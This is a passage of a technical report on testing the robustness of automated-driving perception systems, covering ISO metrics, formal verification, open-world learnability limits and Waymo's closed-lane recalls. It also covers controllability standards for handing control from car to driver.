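The most direct test is to measure the detector's performance on a reference data set, measure it again on data from the difficult conditions, and calculate the drop. Under ISO's draft, the team must set a threshold before the assessment, and the system counts as robust if the drop is below that threshold. The draft lists the task, the domain, the use case and good practice as factors to consider when setting the threshold, but gives no values.

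A set of small road-sign classifiers from 2023 shows such a drop. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the developers trained them on German signs and then tested them on signs from other countries, keeping only the types that also occur in the German set. One network correctly classified 96.45% of the German signs, 88.17% of the Belgian ones and 81.50% of the Chinese ones. If the largest allowed drop were ten percentage points, the network would pass for Belgium, where accuracy fell by 8.3 points, and fail for China, where it fell by 15.

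The cause of these drops is unclear. The draft requires the two data sets to differ mainly in the condition under test, but the Belgian and Chinese sets share only 23 and 15 of the German set's 43 types of sign. The different mix of types could have made the drops larger or smaller. Measuring only the drop also leaves out the starting level. Under a two-point limit, a detector that falls from 60% to 59% passes and one that falls from 98% to 95% fails, though the second is far better in both conditions.

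Another common version of the test adds artificial corruption, such as blur or noise, to clean data. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested three versions of the YOLO object detector and another detector, RT-DETR, on corrupted photographs. The precision of all four fell steadily as the corruption became more severe, so the size of the drop depends on the severity the tester chooses. It also depends on how the tester applies the corruptions. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes one benchmark that applies every corruption at every severity to every image, and another that applies one corruption at one severity to each image.

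For driving, *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested detectors that use LiDAR, a laser scanner, on the road data sets KITTI and ONCE. It measured average precision, which reflects both missed and false detections, on validation data with a mixture of corruptions. A new training method that prioritizes the data the detector is most sensitive to raised the score over the original detectors by an average of 3.26 points on KITTI and 4.80 on ONCE. Most of this gain seems to come from including any corrupted data in training, since a full-size detector retrained on equal parts of clean and corrupted data scored within 0.74 points of the new method. Because a single test covered the whole mixture, a detector could score well overall despite a large weakness to one type of corruption.

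### Failure rate under a targeted perturbation

If engineers understand a perturbation well enough to model it, they can apply it to each test input, check each response, and calculate the percentage that fail. As with a performance drop, ISO's draft requires a threshold to be set in advance, and the system counts as robust if its failure rate is below it.

Some of these tests need no labels, because the tester only compares the outputs before and after the change. In the draft's examples, which use text, a tester swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and checks that the output stays the same, or adds a positive phrase to a review and checks that the system's confidence that the review is positive does not fall by more than a set amount.

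A detector can pass a performance-drop test and fail a targeted test on the same data. Suppose a team has 1,000 images with one sign each and adds artificial haze to a copy of every image. The team allows a performance drop of up to two percentage points and a failure rate of up to 5%.

| | Detected in haze | Missed in haze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected in clear air | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Missed in clear air | 50 | 50 | 100 |
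| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

The detection rate falls from 90% to 89%, so the detector passes the first test. But its output changes for 60 + 50 = 110 images, a failure rate of 11%, so it fails the second. The detector finds 50 of these signs only in haze, perhaps because the haze softens glare. If the team doesn't count them as failures, the detector still fails the second test because it loses 60 of the 900 signs it found before, or 6.7%.

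A car that passes each sign once is almost as likely to detect it in haze as in clear air, so the one-point drop is a fair measure of overall performance. The targeted test is better for finding causes because it identifies the 60 signs that the detector misses only because of haze. Engineers can then check whether these are mostly distant signs or mostly of one type. If they are all stop signs, haze could make the detector unsafe despite the small average drop.

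Targeted tests cover only the perturbations that somebody has modelled, and artificial haze may differ from real haze. Perturbations also interact, so the draft requires teams to test each one separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations. For the stop sign, these would include snow with low sun. Without labels, a detector passes even if it misses the same sign both before and after the change.

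### Probability of a violation

Instead of applying one chosen change to each image, engineers can estimate how often random changes would cause an error:

P(violation) = Pr[f(x + δ) ≠ y]

Here y is the correct label and δ (delta) is a random perturbation from a distribution that the engineers choose. If the detector misclassifies 30 of 10,000 noisy copies of an image, the estimate for that image is 0.3%. In ISO's draft, the threshold is a critical probability that is set beforehand, and the estimate must stay below it.

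With simple sampling, an error that occurs once in a million copies takes millions of samples to find. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) gives the formula from Stefan Webb and colleagues, whose method the draft cites. They measure how close each sample came to failing by a margin, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. A violation occurs when the margin reaches zero. Engineers can first collect the samples closest to failing, perhaps one in ten, then sample around those and again keep the closest tenth. Six such steps lead to an event with a probability of about one in a million.

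Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of measurement with adversarial testing, in which an algorithm searches for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed size. The draft treats adversarial testing as another form of performance drop. The table gives their results for the ResNet-18 network design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The noise shifts each pixel value at random by up to 0.03 (about eight brightness levels out of 255) or 0.12. The attack is AutoAttack, a strong automated method.

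| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Still correct, noise up to 0.03 | Still correct, noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| With attacks (the PGD method) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The standard network withstands nearly all mild random noise, but the attack makes it fail on essentially every image. The noisy versions of an image that cause errors can be so rare that random sampling almost never finds them, while an algorithm that exploits the network's weaknesses finds them easily.

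The network in the last row is not the best for every car. The noise columns cover only images that each network classified correctly when clean. Assuming that the images each network got wrong when clean stay wrong with noise, the standard network gets about 93% of all mildly noisy images right and the attack-trained network about 84%. With noise up to 0.12, the standard network gets about 45% right and the attack-trained network about 80%. A team therefore has to know how much noise its cameras produce, and whether anyone is likely to attack them, before it can use these figures to choose a network.

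An average probability can also hide weak spots. For the standard network, 97.64% of mildly noisy copies were still classified correctly on average, but about one image in ten had a violation probability above 1%. The estimate depends on the assumed noise distribution. With noise of size 0.1, the network withstood 61.65% of perturbations when the noise was uniform and 44.2% when it followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

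The draft groups two measures of uncertainty with these methods and treats low values as signs of robustness. The first is the entropy of the output, which is low when a network puts nearly all its confidence in one class. The second is how much the answers vary under Monte Carlo dropout, in which engineers run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Neither measure depends on whether the answers are correct, so a network that is consistently and confidently wrong does well on both.

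### Scores that only compare models

Other methods estimate how far an input is from the nearest error. Suppose a network scores "stop sign" 2 points above the next class, and a perturbation can reduce this lead by at most 50 times its size. Then no perturbation smaller than 2/50 = 0.04 can change the answer. The 50 is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply the output can change, and 0.04 is a lower bound on the smallest harmful perturbation.

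Nobody can directly determine the constant for a large network, so the method in ISO's draft estimates it with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that infers the largest possible value from the largest ones in a sample. If the sample missed a steep region and the true constant is 100, the real bound is 0.02, and a perturbation of 0.03 might cause an error that the calculation had ruled out.

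For this reason, the draft sets no pass mark for these methods. It recommends using them to compare models "and not in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness". It recommends the same for curvature analysis, which measures how sharply a network's output surface bends, on the theory that more robust networks have simpler surfaces. A supplier could prefer a detector with a bound of 0.04 to one with 0.02, but could not use the bound as evidence that the detector is robust enough for a car.

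### Formal proof

A formal method can turn a lower bound into a guarantee. In the procedure Part 2 describes, engineers write the network as an exact mathematical function, write the requirement as a mathematical statement, and run a tool that checks whether the function satisfies the statement. The tool returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement) or an inconclusive result.

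A small example shows how such a proof can work. Suppose that "stop sign" leads the next class by 3a − 2b + 0.5, where a and b are two brightness values. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.3 and 0.5, the smallest possible lead is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.7. This is above zero, which proves, without testing any combinations, that no values of a and b in these ranges change the answer.

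In a deep network, the tool carries such limits from layer to layer. They become too loose because the tool does not track every link between values, so the lead may appear to fall below zero even though no real input makes it do so. The tool then splits the problem into smaller cases and recalculates. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 competition work this way and run on graphics processors.

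Part 2 requires a stability criterion to define the input domain, the output values and the expected property. Part 3's statistical thresholds do not apply here. Engineers can ask a closed question, such as whether the variation stays under a given limit, or an open one, such as how large the stable region is. For a single image, a closed question has a yes-or-no answer. For a whole test set, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved local robustness.

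Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method that makes proofs easier, and gave the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. Four of the results were:

| Data and ε | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
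| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Both CIFAR-10 networks trained for the smaller ε are more than 80% accurate on clean images, but for each network at least a tenth of all images are correctly classified and have a proven counterexample nearby. Accuracy and certified accuracy are both much lower for the network trained for the larger ε. Because some images are undecided, it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the wide or the normal network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every undecided image were robust, it would reach 74.6%, against 72.6% for the normal one.

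A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the tool that produced it. On the competition's main set of problems, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, while settling 3,164 problems. Some errors are hard to avoid because many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. An input near the boundary between two classes can satisfy a requirement on one computer and break it on another. Converting a network to lower numerical precision to fit a car's processor creates a similar problem, and ISO's draft recommends a new statistical check after such a change.

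A larger concern is that the formula may not cover real road conditions. The competition also includes 45 proof problems about road-sign classifiers, covering three images for each of three networks at five values of ε. A proof for one image does not cover a different photograph of the same sign. A proof for small changes to every pixel also does not cover a patch of snow, which turns some pixels completely white and leaves the rest unchanged. Engineers can write a separate requirement for snow by letting the pixels in the patch take any value, but they would need one for each position and shape of the patch. The wider ranges also make a proof harder to find.

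## Why can a classifier in an open world never be fully robust?

A proof of local robustness covers small changes to one photograph. On the road, a classifier also encounters things its designers could not list in advance, such as a new type of sign or a stop sign printed on the side of a van. A classifier with a fixed list of classes that operates under these conditions is an open-world classifier. ISO's definition of robustness includes the words "under any circumstances", so full robustness would require the classifier to maintain its intended performance on everything it encounters.

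A classifier that must always pick a class from its list cannot be fully robust in an open world. Allowing it to answer "unknown" prevents some errors, but no training method can guarantee that it will recognise every kind of unfamiliar input. Both limits have been proven. Tiny harmful perturbations and rare events also make robustness difficult, but the common arguments about them do not prove that it is impossible on real roads.

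### A fixed list of classes

Suppose a classifier is trained on the 43 types of traffic sign in the German data set, and the authorities then introduce a 44th. The classifier divides a total confidence of 100% among its 43 classes and reports the class with the largest share, so it will label the new sign as one of the old types, possibly with high confidence. *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey, explains this in terms of feature space, in which a classifier represents each input as a point. An ordinary classifier divides the whole space among the known classes, which helps it tell them apart but leaves no region for anything else.

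The argument assumes only that the classifier must choose a listed class and that it will meet something unlisted. More training on the 43 types cannot prevent the resulting misclassification.

Engineers can remove the first assumption by letting the classifier reject an input. Researchers call this problem open set recognition. Its best-known measure is open space risk, which *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) credits to Scheirer and colleagues, who introduced it in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). Open space is the part of feature space far from all the training examples. For a classifier f, the risk is a fraction:

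R_O(f) = (open space that f assigns to known classes) / (all space that f assigns to known classes)

Suppose a detector uses a single feature with values from 0 to 100. All the stop signs in its training data have values between 40 and 50, and everything outside that range counts as open space.

| The detector reports a stop sign if the value is | Open space risk |
|---|---|
| Above 40 | 50/60 = 83% |
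| Between 35 and 55 | 10/20 = 50% |
| Between 40 and 50 | 0/10 = 0% |

A detector could keep this risk very low by rejecting almost everything, so researchers do not minimise it alone. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) minimises R_O + λR_ε, where R_ε is the error on the training data and λ is a weight. The last rule in the table has no open space risk and makes no training errors, so it is perfect by this standard. But it rejects a genuine stop sign whose faded paint gives a value of 51, and it accepts a picture of a stop sign on a van if the value is 45. The faded sign is a familiar object that falls in open space, while the picture is an unfamiliar object that falls outside it. A detector can therefore have zero open space risk without being fully robust.

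Another option is to train the classifier on examples that belong to none of its classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls these "known unknown classes" and gives background images as an example. This training helps with advertisements and shop fronts if somebody has collected pictures of them, but it doesn't cover the "unknown unknown classes", which are missing from the training data.

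A team also can't easily say how many unknown classes there are. The same literature defines the "openness" of a problem as 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)), where the target classes are those the classifier has to recognise. With 43 training and target classes, openness is 22% if the test contains 100 classes and 71% if it contains 1,000. A researcher can calculate openness for a benchmark but not for the road, where nobody can count the kinds of object.

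*Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) proposes a system that also learns from what it rejects. A novelty detector finds unfamiliar inputs, people label them, and the classifier adds the new classes. Such a system could learn to recognize the 44th sign after the first few encounters. Until then, safety depends on whether the detector flags the sign as new.

### Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs

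Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined whether a detector can learn to notice such inputs. They extended a 2022 paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, by Fang and a larger group. Both papers use a standard framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The detector learns only from familiar inputs, and then meets a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. The task is learnable if some algorithm A satisfies

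E[R(A(S))] − min R(h) ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

for every situation in a stated set. S is a sample of n familiar inputs, A(S) is the rule that the algorithm learns from it, and R is a rule's error rate on the mixture. The minimum is the error rate of the best available rule h. In other words, with enough training data, the learned rule must become almost as good as the best one, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

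The central theorem is that no algorithm can meet this condition if the set contains every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The only exception is the trivial case in which all the available rules reject exactly the same inputs.

The stop sign on the van shows why. Suppose its image is identical to that of a real sign. In one town, 10% of such images come from vans and 90% from real signs. In another town, the proportions are reversed. The best rule accepts the image in the first town and rejects it in the second, with an error rate of 10% in each. But the training data contain only real signs, so they are the same for both towns, however many images are collected, and the algorithm learns the same rule for both. If that rule accepts the image, its error rate in the second town is 90%, which is 80 percentage points above the best. If it rejects the image, its error rate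 is 90% in the first town instead. Deciding by coin toss gives an error rate of 50% in both towns, 40 points above the best.

Fang and colleagues also proved a negative result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. It applies when the available rules have limited complexity but can accept infinitely many different inputs.

The task becomes learnable under narrower conditions, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, and the algorithm can choose from almost every conceivable rule. The algorithm can then accept what it has seen and reject everything else. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but there are about 10^29,592 possible colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, so a fleet would never see more than a negligible share of them.

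A more useful condition is compatibility, which requires one rule that is nearly the best both for a given set of familiar inputs and for every kind of unfamiliar input that could accompany them. The van example violates this condition because the best rule for real signs accepts the image, while the best rule for vans rejects it. Engineers may be able to satisfy the condition by adding information. For example, a laser scanner could show that the "sign" is part of a van's side, so the two inputs would no longer be identical.

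Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic" because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one amount of data is enough for every situation, from non-uniform learnability, in which the amount may depend on the situation. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition. This is of limited help to a safety engineer, who would need to know the situation to know whether the training data are sufficient.

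The theorems therefore rule out a universal guarantee. A detector can still perform well on the unfamiliar inputs found on a particular road, but showing that it does requires assumptions about those inputs or tests with them.

### Small perturbations and their cost

A classifier can fail to be robust even if it is never given an unlisted object. Shafahi and colleagues proved in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018) that, for some data, every classifier has at least one class in which almost any example can be changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong.

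Their proof relies on how distances behave in spaces with many dimensions. If a region covers half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, nearly half of the surface can be more than 0.05 away from that region. In 12,288 dimensions, the number of values in a 64-by-64 colour image, less than one seven-millionth of the surface can be that far away. So if a classifier labels at most half of the sphere as stop signs, almost every point with that label is within 0.05 of a point with a different label. If images of stop signs are spread widely over the sphere, almost all of them are either already misclassified or a small change away from an error.

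The theorem depends on the assumption about the spread. If all images of stop signs fit into less than a seven-millionth of the sphere, they could all lie in the safe part, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Most possible images look like static, and real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Shafahi and colleagues left open whether their result applies to real photographs.

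Tsipras and colleagues made a different argument in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They constructed a problem with two classes and two kinds of feature. One strong feature indicates the right class in, say, 95% of cases, and small perturbations cannot reverse it. Many weak features are each barely better than guessing, but almost perfect in combination. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without perturbations. A classifier that also uses the weak ones can do better on clean data, but an attacker can shift all of them slightly and mislead it. If its error rate on clean data is δ and the strong feature is right with probability p, then:

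accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can therefore have at most 1% × 0.95/0.05 = 19% accuracy under attack. No classifier for this problem can have both the highest accuracy and high robustness.

Measurements on real images seem to fit this pattern. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, training with attacks made a network far more accurate under attack but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 11 percentage points. But Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that such data do not force a trade-off. They measured the distance between the closest images of different classes in standard data sets. For CIFAR-10, it was about 0.21 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while researchers usually limit attacks to about 0.03. Even if attacks shift two such images towards each other by 0.03 each, the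 images remain far apart, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images must exist. Yang and colleagues attributed the trade-off to current training methods.

This is strong evidence against inevitability, but proving that a good classifier exists does not show how to train one, and the distances apply only to the images in the data sets. On the road, a 30 sign and an 80 sign can produce the same few grey pixels from far away. No classifier can tell those two images apart, though the car can wait until it is closer to classify the sign.

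### The heavy tail of rare events

Philip Koopman's *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) bases its argument about automated vehicles on how often surprises occur, meaning situations that the designers did not anticipate and that the vehicle handles badly. If a few types of surprise cause most of the risk, engineers can find and fix them, but if the risk comes from a huge number of very rare types (a heavy tail), most of it will remain after their fixes.

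Suppose a fleet meets two groups of surprises, all equally dangerous:

| Group | Number of types | Each type occurs once in | Surprises per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 100 | 10 million km | 10 |
| Rare | 1,000,000 | 50 billion km | 20 |

Over a billion kilometres, the fleet meets each common type about 100 times, and the engineers fix all of them. The rate falls from 30 surprises per million kilometres to 20, so two-thirds of the risk remains. The fleet also meets about 19,800 of the rare types, nearly all of them once. Fixing all of these as well would lower the rate only to 19.6. A second billion kilometres would bring a similarly small improvement.

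If the tail were thin, with the 20 rare surprises per million kilometres coming from 200 types instead of a million, the fleet would meet each type about 100 times and the engineers could fix them all. Only data from real roads can show whether the tail is thin or heavy, so the argument does not prove that full robustness is impossible. Even with a heavy tail, the total risk could be small enough to be acceptable.

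The example also assumes that each repair works and removes exactly one type. A repair could remove several, because a network that learns from one strange vehicle may handle others. The result could also be worse than the example assumes. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that more data on familiar cases can steer a learned function away from behaviour that is less frequent but still real.

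### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recently had a problem recur after repairs. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes 13 events. In six, on 11 and 19 April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, it had updated the software in all its driverless cars to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car down when it might be in one.

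The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had updated its software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and another that had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything. It then paused driverless freeway rides in all its other markets.

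A fixed list of classes does not explain these events, since Waymo's software already had a response to construction zones. According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A perfect classifier would correct only the failure to recognise the zone. Other recalls have a similar pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that may slow down without stopping when they detect a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

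Closed lanes are also poor evidence of a heavy tail, because eleven incidents in six weeks make them a fairly common surprise for this fleet. They are better evidence against the assumption that a repair removes a surprise, since one category contains many variants, such as a sign on a ramp, a gap between cones or a lane that closed an hour ago. The full series of recalls fits Koopman's argument better. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) lists earlier recalls over the movement of a towed vehicle, pole-like objects, stopped school buses and flooded roads. The second recall in November concerned police hand signals. These are different types of surprise, but a handful of recalls cannot show how much risk remains in types that no car has yet encountered.

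### Human drivers and large pretrained models

Human drivers are not fully robust either. They miss signs in snow, and an unfamiliar sign can confuse them. This is a good argument against banning every system that isn't fully robust, since no driver would pass the same test. But it does not refute the proofs, and one cannot tell from an overall comparison of crash rates, such as Waymo's, which inputs a system mishandles.

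Human drivers' errors are also more independent of one another. If one driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake, as seven did on 18 May. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but wants robotaxis to be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand.

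A more technical reply is that large pretrained models learn from enormous collections of images and text, so less of the world is unfamiliar to them. The benefit is visible on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in odd positions and places. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that ResNet-101, a conventional network, correctly classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 32.6% of ObjectNet. Their pretrained model CLIP had the same ImageNet score but reached 72.3% on ObjectNet. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), Bolya and colleagues at Meta reported that their largest model scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 88.2% on ObjectNet. The two sets contain different numbers of classes, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the large drop on ObjectNet has disappeared.

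This progress matters most for the heavy tail, because if a model handles thousands of strange situations that nobody prepared it for, engineers do not have to address them one at a time. It also makes the learnability theorems matter less in practice, because many objects missing from a car maker's own data will be somewhere in the pretraining data.

The proofs still apply, however. Every object in these tests belongs to a listed class. The model chooses the best-fitting name from a list the testers supply, so it gives one of those names even to an object that is not on the list. Adding a name takes a line of text instead of a new round of training, but somebody has to think of the name first. The best of these models, which scored 88.2%, also misclassified about one ObjectNet image in eight.

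### A claim with limits

Engineers cannot truthfully claim full robustness, so they need to specify the input space in which their claim holds, the residual risk, and a plan for inputs outside that space. For the stop-sign detector, the input space could be limited to daylight, a range of distances and a maximum amount of snow cover. The residual risk would be how often the car may still fail to respond to a stop sign. The plan could be for the car to slow down and ask for help if its camera image is too dark or blurred.

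The plan works only if the car can detect that it has left the input space. It can measure darkness directly, but it cannot measure how much of a sign is under snow if it has not found the sign. The team may therefore have to use a substitute, such as the weather report or snow on the road.

Another approach is to monitor the detector's output. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in the driving simulator CARLA. The monitor's main rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector violated the safety requirement 31 times without giving a warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, low sun hid a pedestrian from the detector for 12 frames, and the monitor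 reacted because someone it had been tracking had disappeared. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently given the pedestrian another label, such as "statue". A fixed list of classes makes this error likely, and a rule about low confidence cannot catch it. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that no real pedestrian may receive the label "statue". Engineers can check this in a simulator, which records what each object really is. A car on the road has no such record, so it would need a second source of evidence, such as a thermal camera.

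A team can also limit the range of inputs a system encounters. Waymo's interim remedy for closed lanes is to take its cars off freeways altogether. Before the cars can return to California freeways, Waymo must give the state evidence that they recognise and react safely to hazards such as roadworks and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

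The residual risk has to include inputs outside the stated space that the plan fails to catch. Suppose one approach to a stop sign in 1,000 is outside the space, the monitor flags 90% of these, and the car misses the sign whenever the monitor doesn't. The car then misses one sign in 10,000 approaches because of inputs outside the space. If it also misses one in 20,000 because of errors inside the space, two-thirds of its misses come from outside. Halving the detector's errors inside the space would reduce total misses by a sixth, while halving the monitor's misses would reduce them by a third. But the 90% is valid only for the kinds of unfamiliar input that the team tested, and Fang's theorem rules out extending it to all other kinds without further assumptions.

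## What makes an AI system controllable?

Plans for unfamiliar inputs often rely on someone or something else taking over. A car in heavy snow may ask its driver to steer, and the battery in the RISE study has a simple monitor that can block the network's output. Both plans need an AI system that is controllable in the ISO/IEC 22989 sense, so that a human or another external agent can intervene in it. (ISO 26262 uses the word differently.)

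ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200, adds two conditions to this definition, which alone does not tell engineers what to build. The system must show the controller (a human or other agent) enough about its state for the controller to act. It must also accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A car that obeys the brake pedal but does not show whether it is steering itself meets only the second condition.

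### States and control points

A state is a stage of operation, such as "driving itself", "requesting a takeover" or "stopped". ISO/IEC recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's task, last long enough to test, be observable, and be reachable through defined operations. A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states count as unsafe, including those whose safety is uncertain. In an "out of control" state, the system cannot receive or execute instructions, perhaps because a communication link has failed.

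Being safe is different from working as specified. A car that parks in a lay-by before completing its journey has not worked as specified, but it is safe. A car that follows its lane as specified is unsafe if the lane leads to roadworks that the specification did not cover. ISO/IEC warns that designers can never be sure they have identified every state of a deep learning system, because they cannot determine all its outputs in advance. They can still define a few states for the larger system that contains the network, and control the transitions between them.

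A control point is a part of the interface where a controller can act, such as a switch or a signal receiver. The span of control is the set of control points that serves a particular purpose. A controller engages control by taking over a set of control points and disengages by releasing them. A transfer of control combines engagement and disengagement, and does not in itself change what the system is doing. For example, a driver who has just taken over may not have steered yet.

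*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads. If the driver brakes harder than the system, this overrides the system's control of speed and triggers a request for the driver to take over. To switch the system off by braking, the driver must also be holding the steering wheel. The span of control for slowing down is therefore smaller than the span for taking over the whole driving task.

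ISO/IEC also defines the cost of control as the resources spent and the external effects. For a car, this includes a few seconds, the driver's attention and the effect on the traffic behind. ISO/IEC suggests that a system that fails to reach its intended state can return to the original one and try again. This may work for software that assesses loans, but a car about to leave its operational design domain (ODD) cannot simply go back to driving itself and needs another state, such as a safe stop.

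TS 8200 covers both functional and non-functional testing of controllability. For the car, a functional test could check whether pressing the brake overrides the system, and a non-functional test could measure how quickly the override takes effect.

### A handover from car to driver

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver watches a film on the car's display, and the car will soon need the driver to take over. Under the United Nations regulation, the handover passes through these states:

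| State | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | The car drives, checks itself and monitors the driver | The car does not recognise that it needs the driver, or makes a request for no reason |
| Request | The car gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stops the film and keeps driving | The driver does not notice or understand the request |
| Escalated request | After 4 seconds at most, the car intensifies the warning, which must now include a physical signal such as vibration | The driver is asleep, or wakes up and jerks the wheel |
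| Transfer | The driver takes the wheel, and the system switches off once it detects an attentive driver or a sufficient steering or pedal input | The driver does not yet understand the traffic, or thinks the car is still steering |
| Manual driving | The driver controls the car | The driver brakes or steers badly |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | If the driver has not responded, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the request | The car stops in a traffic lane and another vehicle hits it |

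The most difficult failure is when the car never sends the driver a request, because the request usually depends on the same perception system that has the problem. If a network classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, the car does not alert the driver, and the later safeguards never start.

During the transfer of control, the system may treat the driver as attentive after detecting only one sign of attention, such as the driver looking mainly at the road ahead. A driver who is looking ahead may still not have noticed a motorcycle beside them. The regulation does address the risk that the driver thinks the car is still steering. When the system switches off, the car must not automatically change to another function that continuously steers or controls speed.

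The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns the driver, and it must request a takeover if the warning lasts 15 seconds. If a driver falls asleep just after passing the check, safety could depend entirely on the automation for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before the car starts to stop.

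### Measuring controllability

Engineers can derive four indicators from these states:

| Indicator | How to measure it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time to human control | Time from the request until the driver steers, brakes or switches the system off | Drivers who never respond, and bad driving after the takeover |
| Effective interventions | Share of deliberate interventions that have the intended effect | Accidental inputs that also take effect |
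| Time to a safe state | Time from the request to stable manual driving or a safe stop | Risks to other traffic in the meantime |
| Missed and false requests | Share of necessary requests that the car does not make, and number of unnecessary ones per 1,000 km | Situations that the testers did not realise needed a driver |

A team needs to look at these indicators together. Suppose it tests 500 situations in which the car should request a takeover. The car makes 490 requests, and 470 drivers take over safely in an average of 3 seconds. The other 20 drivers do not respond, and the car stops safely in 18 cases. The 3-second average leaves out 30 of the 500 situations. Overall, 488 situations (97.6%) end safely. Ten of the 12 failures are missed requests, so faster driver responses would hardly improve the result.

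### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence on the first indicator. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. Takeover time was measured from a request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies covered level 2 automation, in which the driver must supervise the car, and higher levels.

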